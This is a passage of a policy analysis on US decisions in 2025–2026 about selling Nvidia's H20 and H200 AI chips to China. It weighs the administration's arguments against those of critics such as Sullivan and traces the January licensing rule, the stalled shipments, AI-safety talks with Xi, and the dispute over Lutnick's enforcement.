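The administration's most serious argument for selling the H20 was that it would keep Chinese companies on American technology. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to it, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). Sacks wanted to take market share from Huawei. Unlike the claim that the chip is obsolete, this argument answers the security objection directly. On this view, selling the H20 gives China some computing power now, but a ban would be worse for American security in the long run because it would give Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to catch up.

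Programmers write AI software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, the company's programming platform, and so many tools now depend on CUDA that moving to another chip is slow and expensive. The Daily Star's *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning* concludes that Chinese unease about Nvidia will grow but that the country has little choice for now. Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s in early 2025, which suggests they would have kept buying if left to themselves.

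Whether the argument works depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei could fill every order, each H20 sold would replace a Chinese chip, and a ban would mostly shift revenue from Nvidia to Huawei. But Miller told NPR that China could not produce the volume it needed and was "critically reliant" on Nvidia imports. In that case, Huawei would sell every chip it made with or without a ban. H20 sales would take little revenue from Huawei and add a lot to China's total compute, which was the concern raised in the July letter. Chinese developers' habit of using Nvidia's software would still be a benefit, and its value depends on how long the shortage lasts.

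Beijing's response also counted against the argument. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, said in *Back to the Future* that the plan to keep China hooked did not fit with China's drive for self-reliance. Events that autumn supported this view. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of a chip that Washington had just made available, and developers can't become dependent on hardware they don't buy. Beijing may have been holding out for something better, since Trump had publicly raised the idea of a weakened Blackwell. Trump and Xi Jinping talked about chips when they met on 30 October, but Trump said they had not discussed approving Blackwell sales, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025). Huang's own answer on military use also weakens the case for dependence. If China's generals won't rely on chips that Washington can cut off, its economic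 planners have the same reason to be wary, especially after the April ban.

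## The H200 approval and the dispute through 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the government taking 25 percent of the sales. The news site Semafor reported it first, in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025). Other American chipmakers could get similar terms. Blackwell chips stayed off limits, so the decision was something of a compromise, but a generous one. By the formula in US rules, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, which Trump had licensed that summer.

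No article by Sanger on the approval was found. The Times's business newsletter, DealBook, covered it the next morning. In *Nvidia’s China Lobbying Wins Big. But the True Payoff is Less Certain*, DealBook's founder, Andrew Ross Sorkin (2025), asked whether national security was for sale, as critics of the 15 percent payment had asked in August. The newsletter also collected reactions from Congress. Moolenaar predicted that China would copy the chip, mass-produce it and try to put Nvidia out of business. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the sale would "squander America's primary advantage in the A.I. race". The Democrats had the better argument, because China mainly lacks factories that can make such a chip in volume, and buying H200s doesn't provide them.

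### Sanger on the National Security Strategy

Four days before the approval, the administration published its National Security Strategy, which sets out a president's foreign policy priorities. Sanger reviewed it on 7 December in *Superpower Competition* (2025), a news analysis. He compared it with the 2017 strategy from Trump's first term, which called China and Russia "revisionist" powers determined to weaken the United States. The new 33-page strategy devotes more space to China than to any other country, but most of that space is about trade. Sanger called the move away from superpower competition "jarring".

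Sanger's article doesn't mention chip sales, though two of the people he quoted came close to the subject. Peter Feaver, who runs a programme on grand strategy at Duke University, noticed that the strategy discussed China's economy in detail but was vague about military threats in the region. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, said that the greatest Chinese challenge of the next few decades would be in technology, including AI, and that the strategy mentioned these fields only in passing.

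Sanger wrote that the caution about China "appears to have come from the Treasury, and from Mr ...", who was looking forward to a visit to Beijing and larger trade deals. He cited no source for this, but his reading of the document was common. A scholar at Brookings also wrote that major power competition had disappeared as a priority, and a Brookings fellow quoted in Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* thought Trump wanted business opportunities for American companies and no conflict with Beijing. The approval came a day after Sanger's analysis and is consistent with that reading, but it doesn't show what part the Treasury played.

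### Sullivan's objection and the Huawei argument

"This decision is nuts," Jake Sullivan told The New York Times. "We are literally handing away our advantage" (quoted in Phillips-Robins, 2025, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Carnegie Endowment). Sullivan reasoned that China's main problem in AI was a shortage of advanced computing, and that Trump was solving it for China (Fudzilla, 2025).

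Neither account names the Times reporter, and nothing connects the quotation to Sanger. The most likely source is an article by Meaghan Tobin about Biden-era officials who thought Nvidia's chips could give China's AI companies time while Chinese chipmakers improved. This is a guess, since a published summary of that article doesn't mention Sullivan.

Sullivan's premise is sound. Phillips-Robins reports that Chinese developers consistently say a shortage of chips is their main constraint, and that Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing Beijing for access to the H200. Chinese state media say much the same, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which reviews the Chinese debate over whether to buy the chip.

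*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes the premise. It estimates that China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing power, compared with 44 percent for the United States, and finds that a building boom has left China with a surplus. But a country can have too many data centres and still have too few good chips to put in them. If China had a real surplus of AI compute, it would also be hard to explain why Alibaba and Tencent wanted H200s so badly.

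The administration's defence of the sale was that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, which officials thought made the sale less risky, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* identifies the Huawei systems as the Ascend 910C chip and the CloudMatrix 384, a cluster built from it.

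Huawei's individual chips had not caught up. Phillips-Robins puts the H200 about 30 percent ahead of the 910C and says Huawei itself didn't expect to match it until late 2027. Chris McGuire gave a similar estimate of two years at that month's Council on Foreign Relations briefing. The claim holds up better for whole systems, where Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. A CloudMatrix has 384 910Cs, so on the 30 percent figure it has roughly the raw processing power of 295 H200s.

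But that argument only works if Huawei has plenty of chips, and it doesn't. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that, adjusted for performance, American companies would produce at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. A Chinese company may be able to buy a system as good as Nvidia's, but Chinese companies as a group can't buy nearly enough of them. Sullivan was talking about this shortage, so the existence of a good Huawei cluster doesn't rebut his point.

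The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the administration's other argument, that sales keep China dependent on American technology, because Chinese buyers would not need Nvidia if Huawei could supply them just as well.

### How many chips?

Phillips-Robins opposed the sale but thought the panic premature, because the number of chips sold matters more than the chip model. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that without limits China would buy more than two million H200s in a year, 40 times the standard national quota under Biden's abandoned diffusion rule. Purchases on that scale would cut the American lead in installed AI compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand chips would help the companies that got them but leave the lead largely intact. Many of those chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have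 smuggled in or rented through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

Trump had kept the licence requirement, which let the Commerce Department set quantities and revoke permission at any time. Phillips-Robins expected a slow trickle, as in the Gulf. Trump had promised enormous chip deals there in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered 35,000 chips.

The approval did some damage regardless of how many chips were sold. Washington had spent years asking Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up sales to China on security grounds, and those governments could now ask why they should keep doing so. This matters most for the Dutch, because of ASML's chipmaking machines. Trump also seemed to have got nothing from Beijing in exchange, since he had secured his trade truce in October without offering the H200 and approved it six weeks later.

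### The January rule and the missing shipments

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. Under the rule, it would consider licences for the H200 case by case, subject to several conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the rule allows. China can receive at most half as many as Nvidia sells to American customers. Buyers must show that they have adequate security procedures, and they may not use the chips for military purposes.

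TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requires chips bound for Chinese customers to enter the United States first, where the government can collect its 25 percent as an import duty. *Scoop*, by Axios reporters Caputo and Curi (2026), describes the charge as a tariff. An import duty avoids the most obvious legal problem with the 15 percent payment, the constitutional ban on taxing exports, though a challenger could still argue that a duty on chips headed for China is effectively an export tax.

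The conditions are uneven as security measures. The laboratory test is easy to check. The cap is looser than it sounds because it rises with American demand. If Americans bought two million H200s, China could have a million, several times what Phillips-Robins thought tolerable. The ban on military use is the weakest condition because, as Phillips-Robins had already pointed out, the US government would struggle to stop chips from changing hands once they were inside China. The day after the rule came out, Matt Pottinger, a White House Asia adviser in Trump's first term, told a congressional hearing that the administration was on the "wrong track", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

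By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but Nvidia had not delivered a single chip, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*. Jensen Huang raised hopes of a breakthrough that week when he joined Trump's trip to Beijing at the last minute, boarding in Alaska. On 19 September Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips still weren't moving.

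TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) blames both governments, citing Beijing's security concerns and Washington's export rules. Beijing's reluctance looks like the bigger cause, since Washington had issued licences to named buyers and Chinese officials had signalled their reluctance months earlier. Within a day of Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that buyers might have to explain why Huawei's products were inadequate. Opponents of the purchase in the Chinese press worried about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. By 12 December, David Sacks was saying "They're rejecting our chips" in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought China had worked out the American strategy of taking business from Huawei. If so, the strategy was flawed from the start, because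 it could make China dependent only if China didn't recognise that aim.

By September 2026, the stalled sales had neither given China the computing power that Sullivan feared nor brought Nvidia the customers that Sacks wanted. Sullivan's argument remains untested, because it was about what would happen if the chips arrived. The stall weakens the administration's argument more, because that argument depended on Chinese companies buying the chips.

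### Government review of new models returns

Meanwhile, the administration was partly reversing its own approach to AI safety. On 4 May 2026, the Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and officials to study how the government could vet new models before release. Sanger did not write that report; Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits it to Tripp Mickle, Julian E. Barnes, Sheera Frenkel and Dustin Volz.

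The cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. About 50 companies had access, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120. The administration had tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, but other officials were now trying to get Mythos into government agencies.

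Some officials wanted the government to see new models before release but not have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June made review voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, early access to their models.

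Platformer compared the emerging system to Biden's, and the two did have a similar purpose. Trump's officials had accepted that the government should know what a powerful model can do before its release, an idea they had mocked a year earlier. But Biden's order had required developers to report their test results, while Trump's made participation voluntary. A compulsory system would also have had problems. Platformer notes that critics feared the administration would use any licensing power to punish models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies.

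Platformer also predicted that the change of mood would lead to a push for tighter chip controls. Sacks, the leading advocate of looser controls, had recently left his job as AI czar to join a council of science advisers.

### Sanger in Beijing and the later summits

Sanger covered Trump's 14 May meeting with Xi from Beijing. His news analysis, *Trump Was Flattering, Xi Was Resolute. The Difference Spoke Volumes* (2026), contrasts Trump's praise for his host with Xi's warning about Taiwan, which came within minutes. In Sanger's view, China now behaved as a peer superpower. He noted that the White House's account of the day left out Taiwan, rare earths and China's nuclear build-up.

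Sanger's analysis mentions AI once. Trump had brought a group of American executives, and Sanger remarked that Xi had no equivalent group and nobody from DeepSeek, which he described as "at the heart of the battle" with American AI firms. A shorter version in The Nightly, an Australian paper, omits this remark. Neither version mentions chips, although the H200 licences were unresolved that day. Sanger did quote Rush Doshi, a China scholar at Georgetown University who had worked on Biden's National Security Council. Doshi thought Xi's talk of "strategic stability" was an attempt to lock in a truce that suited China and would outlast Trump. He had also warned in December that selling the H200 might be "possibly decisive in the AI race". If Doshi is right about the truce, Beijing could also call new export controls a violation of it, though his own examples were disputes over China's excess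 manufacturing capacity and American military rebuilding in the region.

The United States and China discussed AI in Beijing but signed nothing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead.

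Trump and Xi got a little further when Xi came to the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs. But they agreed to create a channel for talking about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The meeting settled nothing on chips. Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce, which left technology restrictions and rare earths for the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

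That round took place in China on 19 November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) previewed the meeting as coming amid tensions over AI. Trump again rejected global regulation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. General news searches turn up no article by Sanger on either the September or the November meeting, but he may well have written one, since his beat includes summits with China.

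### Who was holding up enforcement?

By November the administration's internal argument had shifted from legal sales to illegal ones. Caputo and Curi reported on 11 November that Trump had approved action three times that year, in May, in August and on 5 November, against companies that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled each time. The main target was Megaspeed. The Commerce Department can restrict such a company by requiring a licence for anything it buys, without changing the rules on chip performance.

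In their account, Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November why his department hadn't acted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, by then also national security adviser, took Bessent's side. Lutnick seemed to agree but said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump called Elon Musk, who backed the restrictions. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China", and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. "Let's get it done," Trump said. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to draw up some options, but six days later the department still hadn't acted.

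Caputo and Curi spoke to six high-level sources, some of whom had only been briefed on the discussions. Everyone they quote is critical of Lutnick, so the article is best read as his opponents' version. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. But the central claim is easy to check, because if Trump had approved restrictions on Megaspeed in May, there should have been some by November.

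Lutnick's motives are harder to establish. He and Trump had accepted Huang's argument that selling China weaker chips keeps it dependent, which gave him some reason to worry about a new fight with Beijing. Critics asked whether his ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Huang, who was no longer running Nvidia, had weakened oversight, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the Times had linked his family's firm to a data centre in Malaysia that may serve Tencent. That link is a conflict of interest worth investigating, but it doesn't show why he delayed.

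Bessent's role complicates Sanger's reporting from the previous December, which had traced the administration's caution about China to the Treasury. Eleven months later, the Treasury secretary was leading the push to punish chip diversion. Bessent could want a trade truce and still object to smuggling, and the restrictions he wanted would not have cancelled any H200 licences. When Congress moved to tighten the chip rules in mid-November, Bessent responded, "We just need them enforced". Lutnick, whose department would have to enforce them, was joining Trump's trip to China.
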